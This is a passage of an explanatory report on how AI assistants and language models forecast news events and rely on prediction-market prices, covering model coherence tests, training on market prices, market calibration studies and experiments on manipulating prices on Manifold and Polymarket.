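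The average across 100 cases ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst of the 15 models. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, but those scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain of the wrong outcome.

Randomness was not the main cause of the contradictions, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the model's contradictions almost disappeared. People who ask an assistant about a breaking story rarely ask related questions together. One user may ask whether there will be a deal by Friday and another whether there will be one by the end of the month, and nothing ensures that the second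 probability is at least as high as the first. These results are for stock returns, though, and the problem could be much larger or smaller for ceasefire talks.

### Training a model to match the market

Developers might improve these estimates by training models on forecasting questions. The obvious method is to reward the model according to each event's outcome, but a single outcome is noisy and can favour the worse of two forecasts.

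Levy tried using market prices instead. The training set was the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, each with a news summary written by one of Perplexity's models. For each question, a small model from the Qwen 2.5 family wrote 16 answers, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. If the market price is $m$ and the model answers $q$, the reward is

$$R = m\ln q + (1-m)\ln(1-q)$$

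which is highest when $q = m$. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42, passing the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62. Larger Qwen models ended up in about the same range, which Levy takes as a sign that the short summaries were holding them all back.

Levy compared the two kinds of training signal on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the model learned from the correct answer, for example 40. Another learned only from the result of a weighted coin flip, which for that problem would be 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. The first version got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%, which was no better than a model trained only to format its answers correctly. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that part of the training method was later found to harm calibration, and that this weakens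 the results for training on outcomes.

Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained on them learns any consistent bias they contain. Suppose that events priced at 5 cents happen 2% of the time. A model that answers 5% gets an average reward of −0.199, while one that answers 2% gets −0.215, so training on prices would push the model away from the true rate. Random errors in prices are less harmful because they tend to cancel out over many questions. Training on outcomes is slower, but it would eventually move the model towards 2%.

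Levy's evaluation can't detect this problem, because it also used market prices as the correct answers. For example, the contract on a US–Iran announcement by 26 May 2026 was priced at 76% three days before the deadline, and no announcement came. A model trained and tested on that price would get full marks for answering 76%, and the failure of the talks would not affect its score. If traders were regularly too hopeful about peace talks, the model would learn to be too hopeful as well. How serious this is depends on how accurate prices are.

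### How news in the prompt changes a forecast

Levy also found that even after training, the models were consistently misled when the news summary was wrong. One question asked whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. In its summary, Perplexity cited missile exchanges on 24 June, the day the ceasefire began, and concluded that the market would have resolved to "yes". A trained model had only this summary to go on, so it repeated Perplexity's unjustified confidence and gave a probability of 100%, when the market price was 0.6%.

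Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the market prices better when Levy gave it longer summaries, but the benefit of more information is not always clear. In Metaculus' spring tournament, 11 bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of finding news. A bot with a dedicated news service scored higher than one with no research, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

News can also make forecasts less consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar added a real headline about the company to the stock prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's answers contradicted one another considerably more. Contradictions also rose when the user made an irrelevant remark, such as mentioning having had coffee, and rose most when the user said they felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The headline result shows that news disrupted the model's reasoning, but it does not show that the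 forecasts moved too far in the direction of the news.

Models also differ in how much weight they give to what they read. The University of Chicago runs Prophet Arena, another live forecasting test. In one early example, models read about the same legislative developments and put the probability of AI regulation becoming US federal law before 2026 at anywhere from 35% to 75%. One researcher said that some models "trust all news sources absolutely" and that less advanced ones change their answers very quickly, while more advanced ones are more hesitant. This is an informal observation, but it fits with Levy's results, which came from small models.

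A model that follows market prices may also pick up traders' overreactions. Good Judgment's example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung sharply towards implying that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The example shows why an assistant that relies on prices can't correct the market when it overreacts, but it isn't evidence that markets usually overreact, because Good Judgment chose a case that favours its own forecasters.

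Metaculus uses a standard prompt to tell its own bots to state what would happen if nothing changed, and to remind them that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for news, since reporters write about talks that seem to be making progress more often than about talks that are stuck. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to "no".

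None of these studies directly measures overreaction to a rumour. Researchers could test for it by asking a model for a probability, then asking again in a new session with a single unconfirmed report added. They could compare the size of the change with how often similar reports had turned out to be true. They could also vary the report's wording, because Kwon's experiments with office requests suggest that models may treat "reportedly" much like a plain assertion.

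### When nobody asks for a number

All of these tests ask the model for a probability. Before the model answers, Metaculus' prompt also has it write down how much time is left, what would lead to a "yes" and what would lead to a "no". Someone who asks for the latest news on ceasefire talks doesn't ask for any of this. The assistant summarizes articles, and its wording may depend more on those articles, or on newspaper style, than on any estimate the model could produce.

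In Belem and colleagues' rewriting experiments, models' own judgements of scientific claims were almost unrelated to how the wording changed. Nobody running the forecasting tests checked whether models' probabilities are similarly unrelated to their wording when they summarize news. A model might give the ceasefire a well-founded 55% chance when asked for a forecast, and still write "a deal is imminent" when summarizing the same articles.

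## How accurate market prices and tournament forecasts are

An assistant that quotes market prices, or a model trained to match them, depends on those prices being accurate. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025), a widely reported study of the 2024 US election, suggests that they are often wrong. It covers more than 2,500 political markets and over $2 billion in trades from the last five weeks of the campaign. Its accuracy scores were 93% for PredictIt (a small exchange that limits each trader's stake), 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket.

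These figures are hit rates. As Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains, a market counted as accurate if it predicted the outcome better than chance. For a yes-or-no contract, that means a price above 50 cents if the event happened, or below 50 cents if it didn't.

The figures are a poor guide to which exchange is most accurate. According to the revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?*, PredictIt's 93% is for the eve of the election, when traders knew the most, while the figures for Kalshi and Polymarket are averages over all active political markets. The exchanges also listed different questions. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many markets on things like the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word, and these were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket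 no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking for the same election, based on average daily Brier scores for the national race. The last column below gives the constant probability of a Trump win that would have produced each score.

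| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent chance for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Four markets without PredictIt's cap, including Kalshi | 0.166–0.185 | 57–59% |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | 53% |
| Silver Bulletin (poll model) | 0.241 | 51% |
| FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* (poll models) | 0.252 | 50% |

All of these scores depend on one result. If Harris had won, the four markets would have scored about 0.33 to 0.35 and the poll models about 0.25 with the same probabilities, which would have reversed the ranking. Kalshi also beat the poll models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so those results add little independent evidence. Kalshi supplied the trading data for the study.

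### Kalshi's reply

Kalshi's head of media relations, Jack Such, rejected Clinton and Huang's method. In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, he argued that calibration is the right measure and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that standard.

He is right that hit rates can mislead. If a calibrated market prices 100 events at 60 cents, 60 of them happen and 40 don't. Measured by hit rate, the market is wrong 40% of the time, even though 60% was the correct forecast for events of that kind. A perfectly calibrated exchange with half its markets at 60 cents and half at 95 cents would have a hit rate of only 77.5%, about the same as Kalshi's.

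Real prices show the same effect. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, examined 347,373 Kalshi markets halfway through their lives. Of these, 88% were priced between 45% and 50%. Their average price was 47.5%, and 45.8% of the events happened, a calibration error of under two percentage points. But the favoured answer, "no", was right only 54% of the time.

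Those markets were mostly short, recurring contracts with odds near 50%, so they are weak evidence of how accurately Kalshi prices a ceasefire. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) separates the results by subject. On Kalshi, the average gap between price and frequency was 0.8 percentage points for sports and 0.7 for cryptocurrency, but 11.7 for politics. Sports made up two-thirds of the trades, so Kalshi can be very well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on politics, the subject that matters most for news.

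Clinton told DL News that his paper wasn't really about accuracy. He thought the more important finding was that exchanges priced the same presidential contract differently, and that daily changes in those prices were "largely unrelated". The price levels were imperfectly correlated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1. In more than half of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices tended to reverse the previous day's move. Clinton concluded that traders were often reacting to one another instead of to political news.

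Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. A count of days doesn't show how large the gaps were, and a gap of a cent or two may not cover the cost of trading on it. The prices of "Dem wins by 6% to 7%" and "GOP wins by 6% to 7%" could sensibly rise together if traders came to expect a wider margin without knowing who would win, though DL News treats the times they rose or fell together as mistakes. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied price changes within the day on nine betting platforms and found that Polymarket led at five-minute intervals and Betfair, a British exchange, led at hourly ones. That would be hard to explain if traders on each platform ignored the others.

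The reversals are still a good reason not to read much into one day's move. If an assistant reported "Harris's chances rose today" after a three-point change on one exchange, that change could be absent from other exchanges and gone the next day.

### What a political price of 70 cents has meant

Le used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate how often events at each price actually happened. If $p$ is the price and $P$ the frequency, the model is

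$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Prices are perfectly calibrated when $a=0$ and $b=1$. They are too close to 50% if $b$ is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1. The table gives Le's estimates of $b$ for Kalshi, grouped by how much time was left until the market closed.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
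| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Suppose an assistant finds a political contract at 70 cents a few days before it closes and tells the user there is a 70% chance. The price implies odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. Raising them to the power 1.83 gives 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. About 83 of 100 such events would happen, so the assistant's answers would be underconfident. A price of 30 cents would correspond to about 17%, so the assistant would make unlikely events sound too likely. This would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.017 per question, but a reader may act differently on "very likely" than on "more likely than not".

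These results don't justify an assistant turning every political 70% into 83%. The calculation assumes that $a$ is zero. On Polymarket, where political prices were also too close to 50%, the average slope of 1.45 gives 77%. The estimates also differ within politics. For Kalshi contracts about the Trump administration, which are probably closer to breaking news than election bets are, $b$ ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left, so a price of 70 cents would have corresponded to a probability of 61% at one extreme and 80% at the other. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise, because thousands of trades can depend on the same event.

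In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were less well calibrated than smaller ones, although they might be expected to reflect better information. The calibration slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so a price of 70 cents meant a probability of about 73% for the single-contract trades and 81% for the larger ones. On Polymarket, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

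The cheapest political contracts have also been overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that people who bought political contracts on Polymarket for under 10 cents lost 46% of their money on average, before fees. At that rate of loss, an event priced at 5 cents has less than a 3% chance of happening. The loss was only 16% when every contract counted equally, regardless of trading volume, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size. They found no such pattern in sports.

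Biased prices can still be more accurate than other forecasts. Kalshi's weather prices were too extreme in the last day, but *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) found that they predicted the next day's high better than public forecasts did.

### Why prices differ from probabilities

Trading costs keep traders from correcting small errors. Kalshi charges about $7p(1-p)$ cents per contract, where $p$ is the price in dollars, so the fee is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. Suppose the highest offer to buy is 68 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 72. A trader who believes the chance is 73% would pay 72 cents plus a fee of 1.4 cents and expect to lose money, so the displayed price stays at 70%. Fees can't explain the problem in politics, though, because Le found that they were about the same as in sports.

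A wide gap between offers to buy and sell isn't a reliable sign that a market's price is inaccurate either. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that markets with wider gaps had smaller forecast errors, and suggests that obscure markets attract specialists.

Tying up money until a contract resolves is a larger problem for distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and has a true probability of 60%. The buyer expects to gain 10 cents, which is an excellent return overnight, but over five years a bond paying 4% would turn the same 50 cents into about 61 cents with much less risk.

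This pushes prices towards 50%, because the two sides of a bet tie up different amounts of money. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event costs 20 cents and betting against it costs 80. Traders who think the price is a little too low can earn a good percentage return by buying, while traders who think it is a little too high earn very little on their 80 cents and may not bother. Low prices therefore drift up, and high prices drift down for the same reason.

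An earlier study of the exchange Intrade estimated the resulting error at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. The newer paper found only 0.72 points in a simulation with language models as traders, and interest payments removed most of the loss of accuracy. Kalshi and Polymarket now both pay interest on some positions. The problem matters little for most questions about breaking news, which usually resolve soon, and it can't be the main reason political prices were so far off within a week of closing.

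Risk preferences are another possible cause. Manski showed that prices can differ from average beliefs even when traders care only about expected winnings, and some traders also enjoy risk. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites evidence from racetracks and lotteries that people like cheap bets with large payoffs, which could keep the price of a 3-cent contract above its true probability. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides may also keep prices in political markets near the middle, but the trading data can't show which explanation is right.

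### A deadline the reader didn't ask about

Even an unbiased price can answer the wrong question. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would happen by a particular date. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, give three of the prices:

- by 28 February: 20%
- by 31 March: 63%
- by 31 December: 75%

A user who asks whether the US is going to attack Iran probably has no deadline in mind. An assistant can make an attack sound unlikely by quoting the first price, or imminent by quoting the last price without its date. Together, the prices imply that traders expected a strike that year and that, if it came by December, they gave it a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of coming within the week.

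Fan and colleagues looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first news report, prices were above 50% for only 56% of them, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, whose dates traders knew in advance. A low price the day before is therefore weak reassurance that nothing is about to happen. The prices could still have been well calibrated. If 100 contracts trade at 20 cents and 20 of the events happen, the prices are well calibrated even though all 20 events were priced below 50%.

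Polymarket reported that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before resolution. For comparison, a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right about three-quarters of the time, because 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets resolve to "no".

Other work also finds the largest errors in the kind of market a news assistant would use. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) classified Polymarket's 1,000 deepest markets and found that 68% of the trading volume was in well-calibrated ones. Popular markets with large errors included those on the 2024 presidential race, surprise action involving Iran and fast-moving political news.

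### Markets compared with tournaments

There are few good comparisons because markets and tournaments rarely cover the same question at the same time. In one exception, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's superforecasters on interest rate decisions at 25 meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.102 against 0.126, and were ahead on 76% of days. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts. Rate decisions are also scheduled, and many professionals follow them closely, so the result may not apply to ceasefires or military strikes.

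On ForecastBench's market questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports Brier scores of 0.074 for the superforecasters' median and 0.097 for the market. But the superforecasters could see the market's forecast before making their own, so the result mainly shows that skilled people can improve on a forecast they are given.

Hypermind falls between the two types: people trade with play money, and the best traders win small cash prizes. After adjusting for the mix of topics, Servan-Schreiber puts Hypermind's Brier score at 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. The report is Hypermind's own and the questions weren't identical, so Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three are about equally accurate. If so, good forecasts don't require large stakes.

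Metaculus is harder to compare with the real-money exchanges, because Asterisk (2026) tried and found too few questions in common. Their forecasts for the 2024 presidential race were at least close. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Metaculus was consistently about four points more favourable to the Democrats than Polymarket until early October. Tournaments seem to be at least as accurate as markets where anyone has compared them, but much of the evidence comes from organizations with something to sell.

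Markets have a clearer advantage in speed. Fan and colleagues found a median difference of two minutes between the first qualifying news report and the time when the price rose above 95% and stayed high. A tournament forecast changes only when forecasters return and enter new numbers, which could take hours or days. Markets with little money in them can be slow too. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied Kalshi's prices during live games and found that prices in such markets moved in the right direction after news, but not far enough at first.

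### How many stories have a useful price

In the Asterisk article, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company counted the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that might give the public useful information. The count covered all markets from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus some older ones on Kalshi. Removing sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment and similar categories reduced the total from about 194,000 to 13,500. The author then sorted those by the kind of benefit they might offer, which left 6,797.

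| What the market tracks | Number of markets | Median trading volume |
|---|---|---|
| Risks, such as wars, epidemics and bank failures | 2,821 | $82,000 |
| Whether leaders' claims come true | 184 | $44,200 |
| Policy decisions, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $30,000 (late 2025) |
| Wider effects of news, such as inflation | 1,647 | $13,000 (late 2025) |

The risk markets are the most relevant to breaking news, and there were only three or four new ones a day. Many of them repeat a question with a different deadline, so the 2,821 markets cover far fewer separate events. For example, Polymarket listed 63 contracts in 2026 on when the US would strike Iran.

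The median of $82,000 is also smaller than it seems, because it is the total traded over a market's whole life. For a market open for a month, that is about $2,700 a day, and half of the risk markets traded less than $82,000 in total. Many of them are therefore likely to be thin, at least some of the time.

Low trading volume doesn't always make a market less accurate. Asterisk found that higher-volume markets were more accurate only among those lasting 90 days or more, and Clinton and Huang found no link once they allowed for the type of market. But some thinly traded markets have forecast poorly. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House races six days before the 2024 election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. Their Brier score was 0.241, barely better than answering 50% every time, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192. In December 2021, another Kalshi market put the chance that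 Germany's COVID cases would pass a certain threshold at 3%. A week later, the Omicron wave hit and cases passed it. Kalshi's COVID markets averaged just $8,000 each. Low volume also makes a price easier to move deliberately.

Tournaments fill some of the gaps left by markets. Metaculus has published thousands of forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years. But a forecast can be quoted only after someone has written the question and its resolution rules and enough forecasters have answered it.

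According to an article in Asterisk, a story must already be quite large before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful probability, so an assistant is least likely to find a good aggregate forecast in the first hours. The writer had seen journalists cite market odds on conflicts already under way, but never a news story that began with a market.

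## How market prices can be manipulated

A political campaign could make its candidate look like the favourite by buying the candidate's contracts until the price goes up. An assistant that quotes the price would then give its users a probability that the campaign had paid to raise. Economists used to worry little about this because other traders can profit by correcting a false price. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts to manipulate prices had little visible effect on them "except during a short transition phase".

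### Pushing 817 prices by five points

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation on Manifold, a site where people bet a play currency called mana, mostly on questions written by other users. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly sorted 817 yes-or-no markets into three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Because the direction of each bet was random, the bets contained no information about the events. Many of the questions were about the US election, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, or AI.

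The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the first two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the effect of the bets, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the bets | Gap in average price (points) | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The gap combines an upward push and a downward one, so the average market was off by half the gap, or about 3.7 points after a week and 2.8 points after two months. By day 60, 46 of the markets had resolved, which moves a price close to 0 or 100 regardless of any earlier push. Excluding those markets, the gap was 5.9 points. The later estimates are less precise because real news had moved prices in the meantime. The 95% confidence interval for the 60-day gap runs from about 3 to 8 points.

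Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table shows the gap after a week.

| Feature of the market | Gap where present or above the median | Gap where absent or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

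All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. They didn't assign these features at random, so a busy market might have recovered quickly for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

### What play money leaves open

Manifold's users couldn't turn mana into dollars, so they may have cared less about correcting prices than traders on Polymarket do. But they had some financial motive, since they could donate their winnings to charity at a rate of 100 mana to the dollar. When Manifold announced that donated mana would soon be worth a tenth as much, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold in a week.

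The small size of the markets is probably a more serious limitation. The average market had 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets where a 5-point move would cost 200 mana ($2) or less.

A second experiment used real money. In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in another currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi published their plan before placing any bets, then pushed 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. On all six days with complete data, prices were higher in the group they had pushed up. Among markets with recent trading, traders undid 43% of the push in the real-money markets and 51% in the play-money ones, so real money made no obvious difference.

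These markets were also tiny, with an average of $176 in total trading before the experiment. Manifold closed them in February 2025, on the day data collection was due to end.

Nobody has run the same experiment on a market with millions of dollars in it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a 5-point push would last longer there, because reversing it would cost more and other traders might assume anyone betting so much knew something. But in their data, prices recovered faster in the busier markets. No one knows which effect would be stronger in a large market.

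### What a false price costs

Manifold's traders mainly buy from and sell to an automated market maker, a program that holds "yes" and "no" shares and is always available to trade. If it holds $y$ "yes" shares and $n$ "no" shares, the price of "yes" is $n/(n+y)$. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%.

When a trader spends $x$ units on "yes", the program turns the money into $x$ shares of each kind, adds them to its reserves and hands over $q$ "yes" shares. It chooses $q$ so that the product of the two reserves stays the same:

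$$(y+x-q)(n+x) = yn$$

For the price to reach 55%, the reserves must hold "no" and "yes" shares in the ratio 55 to 45, and their product must still be 1,000,000, so they must hold about 1,105.5 "no" shares and 904.5 "yes" shares. The trader spends 105.5 units and receives 1,000 + 105.5 − 904.5 = 201 "yes" shares.

The manipulator has to put up 106 units. If the true chance is 50%, those 201 shares pay 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is only 5 units. In mana, that was worth five US cents.

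Larger pushes cost disproportionately more. Moving the same price from 50% to 75% takes 732 units, with an expected loss of 155, about 31 times the expected loss from a 5-point push. Small distortions are also harder to notice. The cost rises in proportion to the reserves. With 100,000 shares of each kind, priced in dollars, a 5-point push would take about $10,600 and lose about $500 on average, which is very little for a political campaign. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers instead of using this formula, so the cost there depends on how many shares other traders are offering near the current price.

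The same calculation suggests why so few people corrected the false prices. A trader who knows that the true chance is 50% and pushes the price back from 55% can expect to gain as much as the manipulator expects to lose. On Manifold that was five cents, which hardly justifies the time it takes to notice the error, let alone research the question.

### When traders learn from the price

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders may also change their minds when they see the price. A trader whose own estimate is $b$ sees a price $p$ and ends up believing

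$$b' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)b$$

where $\lambda$, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. Suppose the trader's own estimate is 50% and someone has pushed the price to 55%. With $\lambda = 0$, the trader still believes 50% and sees a contract that is 5 points too expensive. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the trader believes 53% and sees an error of only 2 points, so has less reason to sell. With $\lambda = 1$, the trader believes 55% and does nothing.

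When Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of traders with $\lambda = 1$, the false price never moved back. Even with $\lambda = 0$, a market of 11 traders reversed only about 40% of the manipulated price change, because each trader had limited money and was cautious about risking it, though markets with more traders reversed more.

A high learning rate is reasonable because prices usually contain information, and a trader who ignored them would often be wrong. But when someone has manipulated a price, the same habit makes traders less likely to correct it.

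Nobody has measured what happens when AI assistants repeat prices to people who trade, but the model suggests that false prices would last longer. Suppose someone pushes the ceasefire contract from 50 to 55 cents. Before selling, a trader asks an assistant how likely a deal is, and it repeats the price as a 55% chance. If the trader takes this as a second opinion, they count the same price twice, which amounts to a higher $\lambda$ in the model. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve the error the trader sees, from 4 points to 2.

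The assistant might repeat a manipulated price without mentioning the market. In the forecasting tests, models given a market price in their prompts often returned a number very close to it, so a trader who asked for the assistant's own view could still get the manipulated price back. An assistant that worked out its own estimate would instead give traders a reason to doubt a false price, as a Metaculus forecast may have done for some of the Manifold markets.

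Herding, in which traders shift their estimates towards the current price, could well have little effect on how quickly a market recovers from a false price. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a fixed, mistaken belief. Small and moderate amounts of herding barely slowed the market's recovery. The price recovered more slowly and began to swing back and forth only when traders relied almost entirely on it.

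Their traders kept receiving new information about the true state of the race, whereas the traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's model changed their opinions only in response to the price. So an assistant that repeats prices probably does the most harm when there is little other news and few traders do their own research. Professional traders with their own data may never ask an assistant.

Assistants could also make manipulation more attractive by showing market prices to millions of people who have never visited the exchange. Someone who loses $500 to move a price could then mislead far more people than the few hundred traders who would otherwise see it.

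### The case that manipulators improve prices

The economist Robin Hanson argues that manipulators make prices more accurate on average. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader is willing to lose money to move the price to a particular level. The other traders don't know that level, but they have a rough expectation of it and allow for it. If everyone expects a campaign to add about 3 points to its candidate's price, they treat the price as 3 points too high and sell until they have cancelled the expected increase.

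The manipulator's unpredictable trades move the price, but they also let better-informed traders profit. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aims can therefore attract enough informed trading to make the average price more accurate than it would be without a manipulator. Smart and colleagues found part of this mechanism in their simulation, where the typical well-informed trader earned more when a whale was present.

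In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if nobody else changes what they do. His claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and traders might know, and he says it is not an absolute guarantee.

Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment doesn't refute this. They showed that the effects of particular pushes on prices lasted for weeks, but didn't measure whether the possibility of manipulation made Manifold as a whole more or less accurate. Still, someone who asks about a ceasefire on a particular evening gets one price, and if somebody has just pushed it, better accuracy on average is little help.

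Hanson's argument works best when well-funded, knowledgeable traders are already watching the market, correcting an error earns them enough to cover their research, and they have time to correct it before anyone relies on the price. A heavily traded presidential market in the last weeks of a campaign comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike a new contract on a border town, with a few thousand dollars in the market. The argument also assumes that the bet will be settled honestly.

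*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested people who saw only prices, as an assistant's users would. Traders in a laboratory had private information about an asset, and observers guessed its value from the market price alone. Prices helped the observers considerably. In a second version, some traders had a reason to mislead the observers and tried to, but the study found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse. This is encouraging, although laboratory traders who know something about an asset are more likely to spot a false price than Manifold users who would have to research a war.

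### A manipulator or a believer?

In autumn 2024, a French trader known as Théo bet on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. DL News reports that he had $42 million in election bets across four accounts. According to Sherwood News, those accounts held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than 40% of those on him winning the popular vote. Fortune (2024) describes fears that he was trying to change how voters saw the race.

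Théo denied it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had "absolutely no political agenda" and only wanted to make money. Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation.

Several facts support his account. The Block recounts that he noticed Trump did better in polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, and that he paid for his own poll to check. He had also bet most of his readily available money, which is a lot to risk for publicity alone. But he could have believed his poll and still been pleased to see Trump's odds rise.

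Spreading bets over several accounts is consistent with both seeking a good price and manipulating the market. A trader who wants a good price has a reason to hide a large order, because others will raise their prices if they see it coming. A manipulator might use several accounts to make one person's opinion look like many people's. Théo held his bets until election day, but that doesn't show his motive either, because he owned so much that selling would have crashed the price.

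Théo made about $79 million from Trump's victory, but that profit doesn't show why he bought the contracts. Someone who had bought the same contracts purely to help Trump would have made just as much.

A trader's motive matters less to someone reading the price than how much that trader moved it. In Smart and colleagues' model, the error a whale causes equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by how wrong the whale is. A whale with 30% of the money who values a contract 20 points too high would raise the price by 6 points. As in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is an average of traders' estimates weighted by wealth, so a whale who is right moves it in the same way. If someone with a quarter of the money gave Trump an 85% chance and everyone else gave him 55%, the price would be 62.5%. The price alone doesn't show whether the extra 7.5 points are valuable information from a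 better poll or a distortion from a bluff.

Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*, a blog post sympathetic to Hanson, acknowledges that the possibility of manipulation puts an "implied asterisk" next to any market price. It can be unclear whether someone was trying to manipulate a market, even when the information is plainly fake. NPR's report on the invented polls of August 2026 notes that the stunt may not have been meant to influence the markets.

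Manipulating a large market may take a smaller share of its money than Smart and colleagues' whale needed. Their whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause what they consider a meaningful error, but it was only 10 points too optimistic. By their formula, a trader willing to act as though a 50% event were certain could move the price by 5 points with 10% of the money.

Even the presidential market may have had fewer offers to trade than its size suggested. One bettor suffered huge slippage, meaning the price got worse as the order used up the available offers. In The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*, analysts at the data company Kaiko said the market seemed to lack liquidity.

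### Changing the evidence that settles a bet

Moving a market price usually costs money, but a bettor can profit by changing the evidence that decides the bet. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported it in a short post. People had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count under the contract's rules, so those who had bet on "no" needed what landed to have been a fragment of an interceptor.

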